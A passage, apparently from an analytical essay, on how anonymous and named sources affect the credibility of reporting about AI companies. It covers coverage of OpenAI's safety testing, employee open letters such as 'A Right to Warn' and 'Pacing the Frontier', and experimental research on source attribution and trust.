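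The security story handles one claim particularly well. Two people told the reporters that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior OpenAI executive, had taken charge of securing the company's internal systems. Only one of them said that Sottiaux had moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security work, and AsiaOne makes that clear. Readers can therefore be more confident about Sottiaux's new job than about the number of engineers.

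### What "people familiar with the matter" hides

The phrase "people familiar with the matter" could describe an engineer who ran a test, a manager who read the results, an executive, or an executive's lawyer. It also doesn't show whether the person still works at the company. The security story opens with former employees who were not surprised by the recording device, then cites "five people familiar with the matter." If most of the five had left, the argument about current knowledge hardly applies to them, and what they said about access to code may describe OpenAI some years ago.

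Other outlets then retell the story and change the description:

| Account of the Financial Times' report | How it describes the sources |
|---|---|
| *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* | Eight people familiar with the matter |
| TechBriefly | Eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers |
| The Decoder | People involved in the process |
| City AM | A current tester, some researchers and former staff |

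All four descriptions could be accurate, but they would justify different amounts of trust. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) credited the finding only to the Financial Times, so readers have to trust the newspaper.

The same thing happened to the Post's story about GPT-4o. The Post described its sources as people familiar with the matter, and Windows Central called them "several employees." That was a sensible guess, since one of them had said "we," but the Post had not identified them as employees. A reader of Windows Central would think the sources were closer to the events than the Post had established.

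### Sources with an agenda

Sissel McCarthy, who directs the journalism program at Hunter College, thinks reporters using unnamed sources have "a much heavier lift" in making a story credible, because readers cannot know who is making the claim. In *Anonymous Sources and the Trust Factor*, she defends the practice for whistleblowers who fear retribution. But reporters also grant anonymity to people with much less to fear.

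The Post's story about GPT-4o has an unnamed source on each side, a person who said that OpenAI had failed at the process and a representative who defended it. The Post said it withheld both names because the sources were discussing sensitive company information. The representative said that the team had the full support of top executives. It is hard to see what he risked by saying this, and naming him would have let people hold him to his claim that a week was enough.

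Companies can also use unnamed sources to test reactions to a plan. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cites "people familiar with the matter" in reporting that the three companies want to set up their own safety standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. Those people might have been promoting the plan, testing how officials would react, or trying to stop it. Readers would want to know which motive they had, since the companies would be setting standards for themselves.

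Even a frightening story can be good publicity. Hashim's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* quotes Altman describing "fear-based marketing" as an effective way to justify keeping control of AI in a few trusted hands. He was talking about Mythos, a powerful model from Anthropic, whose main competitor he runs, so he had his own reasons for saying this. Still, the story by Mills is open to the same suspicion, but only up to a point, because some of its sources wanted companies to stop training new models, which would be unlikely to help sell shares.

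People on every side of a dispute over who runs a company have a reason to talk, which makes it harder to judge the anonymous accounts of Altman's dismissal in 2023 and of Q*, an OpenAI research project that came up in the dispute. But a source with a motive can still be right. For example, OpenAI's testers may have resented the launch date, but that doesn't change the fact that the tests took a week.

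### What reporters can do about it

The easiest remedy is to describe sources more precisely. This can expose someone on a small team, but the risk is often slight. A staff question-and-answer session with Altman presumably draws hundreds of people, so if the sources for the GPT 5.6 story attended, saying so would have exposed them very little. Reporters can also explain how a source knows something without giving the source's job. "A person who saw the test schedule" is more informative than "a person familiar with the matter," and about as safe if many people saw the schedule.

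A stated reason for anonymity helps readers when it distinguishes one source from another. "Fear of retaliation" suggests that the company could punish the source, while "to discuss sensitive company information" and "not authorized to speak" are equally uninformative.

Documents let readers rely less on the source's honesty. In April 2026, the New Yorker published an investigation of OpenAI that drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents, according to Tech Brew. The documents included memos by Ilya Sutskever, the company's former chief scientist, and more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei took while working there. The magazine used them to argue that Sam Altman had repeatedly given low priority to safety commitments he championed in public.

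People who write documents have motives too. Amodei now runs Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, and readers can allow for that only because the magazine named him instead of calling him "a former OpenAI employee." But he took the notes before Anthropic existed, which makes them better evidence than anything he might say about OpenAI today. For a current employee, however, passing on a document can be riskier than talking, because a company investigating a leak may be able to check who opened the file.

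When sources can't safely provide documents, reporters can still press them for a date, a number or a decision, and then ask the company to confirm it. The Post did this with the GPT-4o tests, and OpenAI's representative confirmed that the testing took a single week. Some of Mills' sources feared that executives would choose profits over safety, which is much harder for a company to confirm or refute.

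## Letters, named employees who stay, and sources who later reveal themselves

The Washington Post's anonymous sources on GPT-4o provided a specific fact, while Coxon was named but gave few specifics. Some insiders have tried to avoid both problems by combining elements of anonymous sourcing and named resignation. They have signed letters alongside colleagues who withheld their names, or criticized their employers publicly without leaving. Others have given documents to a reporter and publicly identified themselves later.

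### Thirteen signers, six of them unnamed

On June 4, 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven signed by name. The other six, all from OpenAI, signed as "Anonymous," and four of them still worked there.

No current OpenAI employee signed the letter by name. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only named signer who still worked at either company. The named signers could talk to the press, and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organizers, did so in the New York Times story that accompanied the letter. The only signers who could describe conditions inside OpenAI at the time were anonymous.

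The signers wrote that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems, but have only weak obligations to share some of it with governments and none to share it with civil society. Employees could fill the gap, except that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues." They asked the companies to make four commitments:

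1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics by interfering with pay or shares they have already earned.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns to its board, to regulators and to an independent organization with relevant expertise.
3. It will let them raise concerns openly, including with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
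4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth demand is the boldest, since few companies would willingly let employees publish company secrets. The signers limited it by agreeing that people should first try an anonymous channel once an adequate one existed. They apparently saw anonymity and openness as compatible, since the second demand protects people who want to stay unnamed and the third protects those willing to speak openly.

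The researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award, endorsed the letter, as did Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Their endorsements gave the demands some weight, but none of the three worked at OpenAI, so they couldn't confirm anything about the company.

OpenAI told the Times that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial," according to Platformer. It had created a hotline for anonymous concerns, and it said it was removing from its agreements some of the more onerous language that Vox had exposed the month before. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* noted that OpenAI had also announced a Safety and Security Committee a week earlier, which included many of its own board members. These steps partly met the first two demands. But the signers also wanted regulators and an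 independent organization to hear concerns, which a company hotline doesn't guarantee.

Casey Newton, who wrote the Platformer article, expected the letter to be a Rorschach test. People who already feared AI would take it as evidence that insiders shared their fears, and everyone else would see another warning without proof. Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI insiders’ latest open letter is a warning against AI* asked whether such letters were yielding diminishing returns. Two years later, about a hundred times as many insiders signed another letter.

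### More than 1,300 signers

That letter was *Pacing the Frontier*, an appeal published on July 28, 2026, to the US government for tools to slow automated AI development. The signers argued that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow everyone together. Stan (2026) pointed out the same day, in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, that they were not yet asking anyone to slow down. The number of signers rose from 1,134 that day to 1,324 by August 2, when the software developer Willison (2026) reported the new total on his blog.

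Besides Dario Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, the named signers included Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist; Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer; Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google; and several of Anthropic's founders. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter.

Such broad support required softer wording. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, called the letter "decent by the standards of 2024" but "softpedaling." The signers open by saying that a better future "is not guaranteed," which Soares thought was a very mild way to describe a serious chance of destroying civilization. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous but defended it, because he thought the organizers could hardly have said more without losing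 signers.

The letter also differed from *A Right to Warn* in whom it addressed. For comparison, Google and OpenAI employees used a third letter, in February 2026, to urge their own leaders to refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450 signers.

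| Letter | Whom the signers asked to act | Signers who withheld their names |
|---|---|---|
| Right to Warn, June 2024 | AI companies, including their own | 6 of 13 |
| We Will Not Be Divided, February 2026 | Their own companies' leaders | About half of more than 450 |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | The US government | 267 of 1,134 on the first day |

Employees seem more willing to give their names when they aren't asking their employer for something. Three letters are too few to establish this, and the first had very few signers, but it is probably true. An Anthropic employee, for example, would risk very little by signing a letter that the chief executive had already signed.

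Even so, nearly a quarter of the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* on the first day withheld their names. In a copy of that day's list, the share was more than a third among Google signers and about a fifth among everyone else. Official support from Anthropic and OpenAI may have reassured their employees, although many of them probably signed before either company had announced it.

### Checking people who don't give their names

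Anyone can type "Anonymous, OpenAI" into a web form, so an unnamed signature is worth little unless somebody has checked it. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reports that the organizers of the February letter said they verified every signature and let signers stay anonymous. The organizers also said they had no connection to any AI company or political group.

Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) described the July signers as "verified" too, but it is unclear how the organizers checked them. They evidently dealt with at least one person individually. An OpenAI employee known online as Roon appears on the list under that pseudonym. He told another X user that he had signed with his real name, but the organizers "decided it's cooler if I'm roon." At least one of the 867 people counted as named in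 the copied list therefore appears without his legal name. A few others gave only a first name or a surname.

It is hard to verify that a letter's signers are employees without exposing them. If organizers send a verification link to a work email address, the employer may be able to see the message. A photograph of a staff badge avoids the company's servers but gives the organizers a record of who signed, which someone could steal or a court could demand. Signers also have less basis for trusting the organizers than sources have for trusting a newspaper. A reporter at AP works under published rules about who may learn a source's identity, while a letter's organizers may be strangers with a recently created website.

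Readers also learn less from these lists than from a careful news story. The unnamed entries on the July list identify only the signer's employer. The named signers include recruiters, salespeople and a content producer as well as people who train models. A reader can give more weight to a pretraining researcher than to an account executive, but can't tell which of them "Anonymous, Google" might be.

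Organizers can fix much of this without naming anyone. Amazon Employees for Climate Justice listed the job titles and departments of 1,039 Amazon employees who signed an open letter, and said it would update the list after verifying new signers. Where a job title would identify someone, a broad category such as "safety research" or "sales" would still help readers.

### Whether unnamed signatures add more than a count

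Skeptics say that an anonymous signature on a letter only adds to the count, since nobody can question the signer. Defenders reply that the count still shows that worry extends beyond the people who have quit.

Unnamed signers mattered far more to *A Right to Warn* than to *Pacing the Frontier*. *Pacing the Frontier* had 867 named signers on its first day, nearly all of them current employees, so readers would have known that many current staff were worried even without the 267 unnamed signers. Without its unnamed signers, *A Right to Warn* would have come from six former employees and one person at Google DeepMind, and OpenAI could have dismissed it as a complaint from people who had left.

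A count also means more with a denominator. Andrew Trask, whom thezvi quotes, divided the July signers by the number of employees that LinkedIn showed for each company:

| Company | Signers on the evening of July 28 | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

LinkedIn's figures are rough, and some of the Google signers work outside DeepMind. The shares are also minimums, since people who hadn't signed by that evening may have been worried, opposed, busy or unaware of the letter. Still, one in ten of Anthropic's staff is a lot for a letter's first day, and it would be hard to attribute that many signatures to a few disgruntled employees.

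The signers agreed on less than the total suggests. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed but commented that he didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who also signed, thought the world might soon urgently want an international slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development." Politicians usually pass over such differences and cite the total, as Rep. Josh Gottheimer did in his office's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026).

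The skeptics overlook other employees as an audience for the letters. People who signed the February letter wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand." John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed the July letter partly because it helped establish "common knowledge," meaning that everyone knows that everyone else knows. An anonymous signature serves this purpose almost as well as a named one if people trust the verification.

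Signatures from coworkers may encourage others to give their names. Coworker.org, a platform for workplace petitions, generally advises against anonymity, but its guide for people starting petitions, *Technical Support and Privacy*, adds that many feel better about using their real names once enough coworkers have signed. Someone nervous about being first could therefore start anonymously and add their name later.

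A named list also lets outsiders follow the signatories' careers over time and ask whether their views have changed, which they can't do with the 267. Coxon signed the July letter as an Anthropic employee, six weeks before resigning. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni signed as OpenAI employees before the company fired them. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, two of the former OpenAI employees behind *A Right to Warn*, are listed under Anthropic.

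### Speaking up and staying

Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks replied to Coxon's thread under their own names while still working at Anthropic, so readers could be sure who was speaking and that the speakers' knowledge was current.

Hubinger, who leads alignment science, confirmed what Coxon had said about his colleagues' beliefs. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, adding that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to." But he believed Anthropic was "trying its best," and he did not accept Coxon's harshest charge, that neither company was acting responsibly. Stanciuc stressed that the 10% was Hubinger's own estimate and not a company forecast.

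Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, said he was writing in a personal capacity. He called Coxon's thread "very worth reading." Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly in the next few years, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. He said the developers continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think they are racing less responsible ones. According to Nolan, he also wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior."

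These replies are good evidence of what people at Anthropic believe, which outsiders doubted more than anything else in the thread. They are much weaker evidence that the beliefs are true, since colleagues who talk every day can share a mistake. Nolan compared Hubinger's figure with a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. Hubinger's estimate was therefore not far from the wider field's, though his covers only ten years.

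The usual suspicion of hype doesn't fit Hubinger well, because it is hard to see how he would gain from telling investors that the company had no plan for its biggest problem just as it was preparing to go public. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the writer Cal Newport found the replies more shocking than the resignation.

Because Hubinger's words were public, readers could also catch mistakes in the retelling. paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, summarized the estimate as a chance of extinction of over 10% "this decade." Hubinger had said "within the next decade," a period that ends about six years later. Anyone can check this by reading the post, whereas a reader who suspects a newspaper of misreporting an unnamed source usually has to trust the newspaper.

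Hubinger and Marks turned out to have backed a view close to their chief executive's. Within days, Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him." Neither Hubinger nor Marks needed to reveal a confidential fact. Their example therefore does not show that employees can safely say whatever they like, and an employee who wanted to publish a test schedule would learn little from it about the consequences.

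### Documents first, a name later

The best-known case of a source who later came forward is from social media. Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on Facebook's civic integrity team, left the company in May 2021 after copying thousands of pages of internal documents. The Wall Street Journal began publishing stories based on them on September 13, without naming her. According to an internal slide reported in one story, Instagram, which Facebook owns, made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls.

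Haugen revealed her identity on the CBS program *60 Minutes* on October 3 and testified before a Senate subcommittee two days later. She had left Facebook before the first story ran, so her employment didn't change between September and October. Her case is therefore a better test than Coxon's of what a name adds.

While she was still unnamed, Facebook paused its plans for a version of Instagram for children on September 27, and the same subcommittee questioned Antigone Davis, Facebook's head of safety, about the research on September 30. Senators could question her about the company's own slides without knowing who had copied them.

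Once Haugen gave her name, senators could question her as well. She could explain how the documents fitted together and what she thought Congress should do. She could also accuse Facebook of repeatedly choosing profit over safety, a broader claim than any single slide supported. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, responded at length on the day she testified and denied the accusation.

Facebook could now respond to her personally, too. It pointed out that she had worked there for less than two years, had no direct reports, had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives, and had told senators more than six times that she hadn't worked on the subject they were asking about. These were fair points about her opinions, but they had little bearing on the slides, which Facebook's own staff had written and the public had already seen. It helped her that the Journal had published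 the slides before she gave her name. Otherwise, the first argument might have been about her. Coxon, who never published any documents, faced an argument about himself within two days.

Haugen's name was only one possible cause of what changed in October. She also showed her face, gave a prime-time interview, offered her own interpretation and testified for several hours. By then, readers had been following the Journal's stories for three weeks, and the Senate was already investigating. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp also happened to go down for about six hours on October 4, the day between the interview and the hearing. To isolate the effect of the name, a researcher would have to show the same story to two similar groups of readers and name the source in only one version.

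## Do readers believe unnamed sources less?

Researchers have tested this question in experiments since at least the 1970s. They usually assign people at random to read a story with or without the source's name, then ask how believable or accurate the story is. A large difference between the two groups' ratings should be due to whether the source was named.

Some experiments found that readers rate a story as less credible when its source is unnamed, while others found little or no difference. The largest experiment suggests that the name itself matters very little. None of the experiments involved an AI company, so they are only a rough guide to how people read AI news. They also measured how believable a story seems, not whether it is true.

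### Experiments in which anonymity lowered credibility

Pjesivac and Rui (2014) tested 620 people in the United States and China. In both countries, readers found stories with only anonymous sources less credible than stories with identified ones. The researchers chose these countries because they assumed journalistic standards differed between them, so American expectations alone probably don't explain the difference in credibility.

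Sternadori and Thorson had reached a similar conclusion five years earlier and made it the title of their article, *Anonymous Sources Harm Credibility of All Stories* (2009). But "all" may be too broad. In *Source Attribution and Perceptual Effects*, Matthews reviews the older experiments and reports a 1981 finding by Fedler and Counts that the effect of attribution depended on the type of story.

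The largest experiment, reported in *Media Credibility and Voter Penalization of Corrupt Politicians in Latin America* (van Klaveren, Murshed and Papyrakis, 2024), concerns journalists who hide their own names. It used a 2018 survey of about 7,560 people in ten cities. Interviewers described a report that exposed irregularities in purchases authorized by a government minister. Each respondent heard that it came from one of four sources: a state auditor, the country's most popular newspaper, a named journalist on social media, or a group of anonymous journalists on social media. Respondents then said how credible they found the report and how likely they would be to vote for the minister. The table shows how the other groups' answers differed from those of the auditor group.

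| Who published the report | Found it credible | Would punish the minister at the polls |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 3 points more | No clear difference |
| Named journalist on social media | 3.9 points fewer | No clear difference |
| Anonymous journalists on social media | 4.4 points fewer | 3.5 points fewer |

The anonymous journalists came last on both questions. But comparing the two social media groups best isolates the effect of naming the journalist, and their credibility differs by only half a percentage point. With about 1,900 people in each group, chance alone would often produce a gap of that size, so van Klaveren and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that anonymity does affect credibility, "albeit marginally."

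Anonymity should also have reduced credibility more here than in a newspaper, because readers who doubt an unsigned post on social media have nothing else to go on, whereas readers of a *Washington Post* story with an unnamed source can consider the newspaper's reputation. People with at least some knowledge of politics did react more strongly. The survey measured this knowledge by asking whether they knew the terms "left-wing" and "right-wing," and it lowered the chance of finding the anonymous report credible by a further 6.7 points.

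### Experiments in which it made little difference

The experiment closest in subject to AI insiders is Smith's *Impact Of Unnamed Sources On Credibility Not Certain* (2007), which showed people a whistleblowing story with either named or unnamed sources. People gave the two versions similar credibility ratings, although editors had long contended that anonymous sourcing damages credibility.

One plausible reason is that whistleblowers have an obvious motive for hiding their names, so readers don't hold it against them. Van Klaveren and colleagues suggest something similar about Latin America, where people may know that journalists who expose corruption face threats. If so, a story that quotes an unnamed engineer who fears dismissal should lose less credibility than one that quotes an executive who anonymously praises the company. However, Smith's experiment is nearly twenty years old, and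 Donald Trump has since made anonymous sources a political issue, so American readers might react differently today.

Two of the older experiments in Matthews' review are consistent with Smith. In 1977, Culbertson and Somerick found that identifying a source did not change how accurate or truthful readers thought an article was. In 1984, Hale found that people were equally inclined to believe three versions of a newspaper story, each identifying its sources to a different degree. Outside the news, *The anonymity effect* (2007) reported that people using health websites generally found anonymous sources as credible and influential as identified ones, despite health organizations' warnings about them.

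A finding of "no difference" can also come from a small sample. Matthews asked 147 British students to read one of four versions of an article about a police raid in London. The versions attributed the key information to security sources, government sources, police sources or nobody ("It is believed"). Their average believability ratings ranged from 2.86 to 3.06 on a five-point scale, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. But each version had only about 37 readers. Given how much the ratings varied, an experiment of this size would usually miss a difference smaller than about half a point, so Matthews can rule out only a large effect. None of the versions named the key source, so the experiment compared only different ways of describing unnamed sources.

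### When a name helps some stories and hurts others

In a 2019 experiment in the journal *Journalism Practice*, Duncan, Culver and colleagues varied whether a political story named its source, whether it quoted the source directly, and how the source was connected to the politics of the story. Each feature had little or no effect by itself, but some combinations changed how credible readers found the story.

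Naming a source can have no effect on average if it raises a story's rating in some situations and lowers it in others. In an invented example, naming a politically neutral source raises the rating by 0.3 points, and naming a source with political ties lowers it by 0.3. If half the readers see each kind of source, the average effect is zero, even though the name changes every reader's rating.

Such a pattern could easily occur with AI employees. Coxon's name allowed people to look up reported links to effective altruism, which probably made the thread less credible to some readers and more credible to others. Those links would not have helped or hurt the credibility of an unnamed pretraining researcher. An experiment that only compared named with unnamed sources would hide this, because it would average over people with very different reputations.

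### Why the experiments disagree

One likely reason is that the stories differed in whether they had other sources. Pjesivac and Rui's penalty applied to stories with only anonymous sources. Every version of Matthews' article also had two statements from a deputy police commissioner and four quotes from local residents, which may have reassured readers about the rest. Many AI stories also combine anonymous sources with others. The *Washington Post*'s report on GPT-4o, for example, also quoted a named OpenAI spokesperson. Pjesivac and Rui's result is probably a better guide to short scoops whose only sources are "two people familiar with the matter."

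The outlet matters too. In a US survey described in Gramlich's *Trust depends on who publishes stories* (2021), 88% of adults said the news organization was at least somewhat important in deciding whether to trust a story, 86% said the same of the sources cited, and 66% said it of the individual reporter. People may not know what sways them, but an experiment in Gallup/Knight Foundation's *NewsLens 2020* (2021) also found that the outlet affects trust. Partisan users rated articles out of five stars. They gave articles from outlets on their own side 1.37 more stars than articles from outlets on the other side when they could see the outlet's name, and 0.51 more when the name was hidden.

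A newspaper's reputation makes its unnamed sources more credible to readers who like the paper and less credible to readers who don't. A resignation post on X has no newspaper behind it, so readers have to judge the person who wrote it. A good reputation can also make false claims more believable. *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword* (Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues, 2025) found in an experiment with 2,580 British WhatsApp users that attributing a message to BBC News made it more credible whether the news was true or false.

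Readers' general trust in news may matter more than how a reporter describes the source. Among Matthews' students, trust in broadcast and online news had a correlation of 0.41 with how believable they found the article. Trust would therefore account for about 17% of the variation in their ratings, while the choice between police, government, security and unspecified sources accounts for less than 1%. The students weren't randomly assigned their level of trust, so trust may not be what caused the difference in ratings.

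### Readers who don't notice

Naming a source can only affect readers who notice whether the source is named. In *Same Scandal, Different Standards*, Duncan, Perryman and Shaughnessy (2021) showed 591 people a story about a whistleblower scandal. They varied which outlet published it, whom it accused, and how fully an editor's note explained the newsroom's decisions. Only 239 people, about 40%, passed the questions that checked whether they had noticed these details.

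Someone scrolling through headlines on a phone would probably notice even less than these study participants did. Inattention may help explain why so many experiments find small effects. If anonymity lowers a story's rating by half a point among the 40% who notice it and has no effect on the rest, the average falls by only 0.2 points. Professional investigators rate anonymous whistleblowers as less credible than identified ones, according to *The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility* (2020), but their job requires them to pay attention to who is making an accusation.

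Readers can also become more interested in who the source is than in the story. Richardson and Scott (2022), in *Who Do You Think Wrote It?*, studied reactions to the *New York Times* essay by an unnamed Trump administration official. They found a tension between people who focused on its message and people who focused on its author's identity. Most AI engineers are too obscure to prompt that kind of speculation, but an unnamed member of OpenAI's board might.

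### Whether explanations help

Newsrooms that explain their use of anonymous sources hope to keep readers' trust. *Designing Transparency Cues in Online News Platforms to Promote Trust* (2021) cites a survey in which people accepted that reporters have many reasons to use such sources but worried that news organizations needlessly left out the justification. It recommends telling readers why the information isn't available on the record, how reliable the source is, and what else supports the claim, such as public documents or named sources. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, instead explains on its website, in general terms, how it verifies anonymous sources. That is safer for the source, but readers can't learn from it how well the reporter checked a particular claim.

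An explanation may also make readers want to know more. Among the 239 people who passed the checks in the whistleblower experiment, Duncan, Perryman and Shaughnessy found that those who saw a longer editor's note wanted journalists to reveal more details than those who saw a short one (average scores of 3.14 and 2.45). The longer note may have reminded people that the newsroom had chosen to leave things out. This would be awkward for a newspaper protecting someone on a twelve-person testing team, since the details readers want might identify the source.

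Readers' politics also affected what they wanted, depending on which outlet had published the story and whom it accused. People may demand more details when an accusation hurts their own side. AI is less partisan than most subjects of political scandal, so this might matter less for a story about testing at OpenAI than for one about a company's dealings with the White House.

### Documents and public records

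A reporter can sometimes cite a document instead of naming a source. *Audience perceptions of government documents as news sources* (Sparks and Wagner, 2025) reports two experiments on how people judge information from different kinds of sources. The Brechner Center, which supports access to public records, summarized the work in *Study* (2025). Its summary describes an online experiment in which 1,210 US residents read routine stories about bridge safety, food recalls and water quality. Some versions attributed the information to public records that reporters had obtained through freedom of information requests, and others attributed it to academic experts, social media or nobody.

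People found the stories based on public records the most credible and informative, ahead of those that cited academic experts. Stories that cited social media did no better than stories that cited no source.

This suggests that a reporter with an unnamed source at an AI company should look for a document to go with the account, but the experiment doesn't show how much a leaked document would help. A government agency released the records in these stories, and in principle anyone could have requested them. If a newspaper reported on a leaked OpenAI memo, readers would have to trust that the memo was real and that the reporter hadn't left out a page that changed its meaning. A court filing is more like the records in the experiment, since other people can read it too. The stories also covered uncontroversial topics, and Sparks planned to test political stories next.

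The poor result for social media may not apply to insiders who resign in a post. "Social media" in general suggests strangers, and readers may have more confidence in a post by an identifiable person, because the company could deny a false claim to have worked there.

### What Americans say they accept

Surveys ask about anonymous sources in general, and most Americans accept their use with some reservations. The most detailed figures come from Gottfried and Walker (2020), *Most Americans see a place for anonymous sources in news stories*, which reports a Pew Research Center survey of 10,300 US adults in February and March 2020.

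| When is it acceptable for journalists to use anonymous sources? | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 15% | 22% | 8% |
| At least sometimes | 82% | 92% | 71% |
| Never | 18% | 8% | 29% |

(The party columns include people who lean toward each party.) Among all adults, 67% said anonymous sources were acceptable only in special cases. That is close to the rules at AP and Reuters, but a survey can't show whether the public and the editors would agree on which cases are special. Most people would probably accept anonymity for an employee who reports a skipped safety test, but might not for one who reveals a release date a week early.

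Pew also asked people how much an anonymous source influences whether they find a story credible. About 21% said a great deal and 47% said some. Republicans were more than twice as likely as Democrats to say a great deal (31% to 13%), and the figure rose to 49% among people who thought anonymous sources were never acceptable. These answers seem to conflict with the experiments that found little or no effect, but people often misjudge what influences them. Pew's respondents were also thinking about anonymous sources because the survey had just raised the subject, while someone reading a story about GPT-4o gets no such prompt.

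The Pew survey is more than six years old, and opinions may have shifted. In a December 2025 Pew Research Center survey, Democrats still had more confidence in journalists than Republicans did, but the gap was smaller than in 2020. The parties may also differ less over anonymous sources now, if attitudes to those sources follow general confidence in journalists.

Readers also draw conclusions when the accused company won't comment. Reynolds Journalism Institute's *No Comment* (2026) surveyed 1,021 Americans aged 18 to 64 who follow the news at least weekly. When they see "no comment" in a story, 39% think the person or organization is hiding something, and 20% trust the story less. So when an AI company ignores a reporter's questions, some readers may find an unnamed employee's account more convincing and others may find it less so.

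The institute also tested two television news reports in which a source hadn't responded. People rated the reporter's effort and transparency higher when the report promised an update once the source replied than when it used a version of "no comment." Reporters covering AI companies could make the same promise without risk to their sources, as long as they do update the story.

### Believing a story and being persuaded by it

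Most of these experiments measure only credibility. But Coxon wanted people to support a slowdown, and the signers of *A Right to Warn* wanted companies to change their agreements. Their success depends partly on whether a story changes readers' views on the issue.

Readers could rate a story as less credible and still be equally persuaded by it. Suppose researchers ask people how strongly they support a law on AI testing, using a five-point scale:

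| What people read | Credibility of the story | Support for the law |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | Not asked | 3.0 |
| Story with an unnamed source | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Same story with a named source | 3.5 | 3.3 |

In this invented example, naming the source raises credibility by 0.4 points but does not make the story more persuasive. The story raises support for the law by 0.3 points, whoever the source is. If the experiment had measured only credibility, an insider would think that giving a name had helped the cause.

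Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess (2022), in *When Do Sources Persuade?*, tested whether credible sources are more persuasive. Earlier studies had often compared well-known newspapers, which differ in many ways besides credibility, so the two researchers invented an outlet called 24hr Nation. In October 2020 they recruited 2,497 Americans. They told a third that the outlet had won an award for independent journalism and another third that its owners had won an "Ignoble Press Award," and gave the rest only its name and logo. About a week later, the first two groups saw a report from a fictitious ratings body that matched what they had been told.

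People who had read that 24hr Nation was unreliable trusted it 0.55 points less, on a five-point scale, than people who had read nothing about it. About half of the effects on people's views of the outlet remained roughly six days later.

The effect on persuasion was much less consistent. Some participants read an op-ed from 24hr Nation in favor of short-time work, a policy in which the government covers part of the wages employees lose when their hours are cut. The op-ed had no measurable effect that day. A few days later, its readers were 0.19 points more favorable to the policy than people who had read about hiking. But the outlet's credibility made no clear difference at either time.

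In the last stage, participants read op-eds on gun control and on protectionism, the policy of restricting imports to help domestic industry. Credibility seemed to matter mainly for the conservative arguments:

| Op-ed's position | Shift toward it, no information about the outlet | Shift toward it, outlet described as credible |
|---|---|---|
| For gun rights | −0.22 points | +0.34 points |
| For protectionism | −0.18 points | +0.38 points |

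Readers who knew nothing about 24hr Nation moved slightly away from the op-eds' positions, while readers who thought it was reputable moved toward them. These differences are sizable, but the result for guns weakened when the researchers adjusted for people's other characteristics, and could then be due to chance. For protectionism, describing the outlet as *unreliable* also seemed to make the op-ed more persuasive, which makes no sense if credibility is what persuades people. Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess call their findings mixed and suggest that both descriptions may simply have made the outlet more familiar.

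This experiment varied an outlet's reputation, which might work differently from an anonymous source in a news story, and half of the participants were over 62. Still, a half-point drop in trust did not reliably make the op-eds less persuasive. Leaving out a source's name generally seems to have a smaller effect on credibility than that, so it would be surprising if it greatly reduced persuasion.

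The Latin American results are a partial exception. Named and anonymous journalists on social media were almost equally credible, but only the anonymous ones clearly reduced people's willingness to punish the minister. Perhaps people want a name before they act on an accusation, even if they find it believable without one. The difference may also be due to chance, and how people say they would vote on an imaginary minister may differ from how they would vote in a real election.

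A source's name may affect what people choose to read more than what they think afterward. In *Influence of unknown media on public opinion*, researchers first asked people which news they would choose, then randomly assigned them to read a story from a familiar outlet, the same story from an unfamiliar outlet, or no story. People were far less willing to choose the unfamiliar outlet, but reading its story could still change their opinions. If the same is true of insiders, anonymity would mainly reduce how many people read them, and Coxon's enormous audience would matter more than how credible each reader found the thread.

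### An experiment that would settle it

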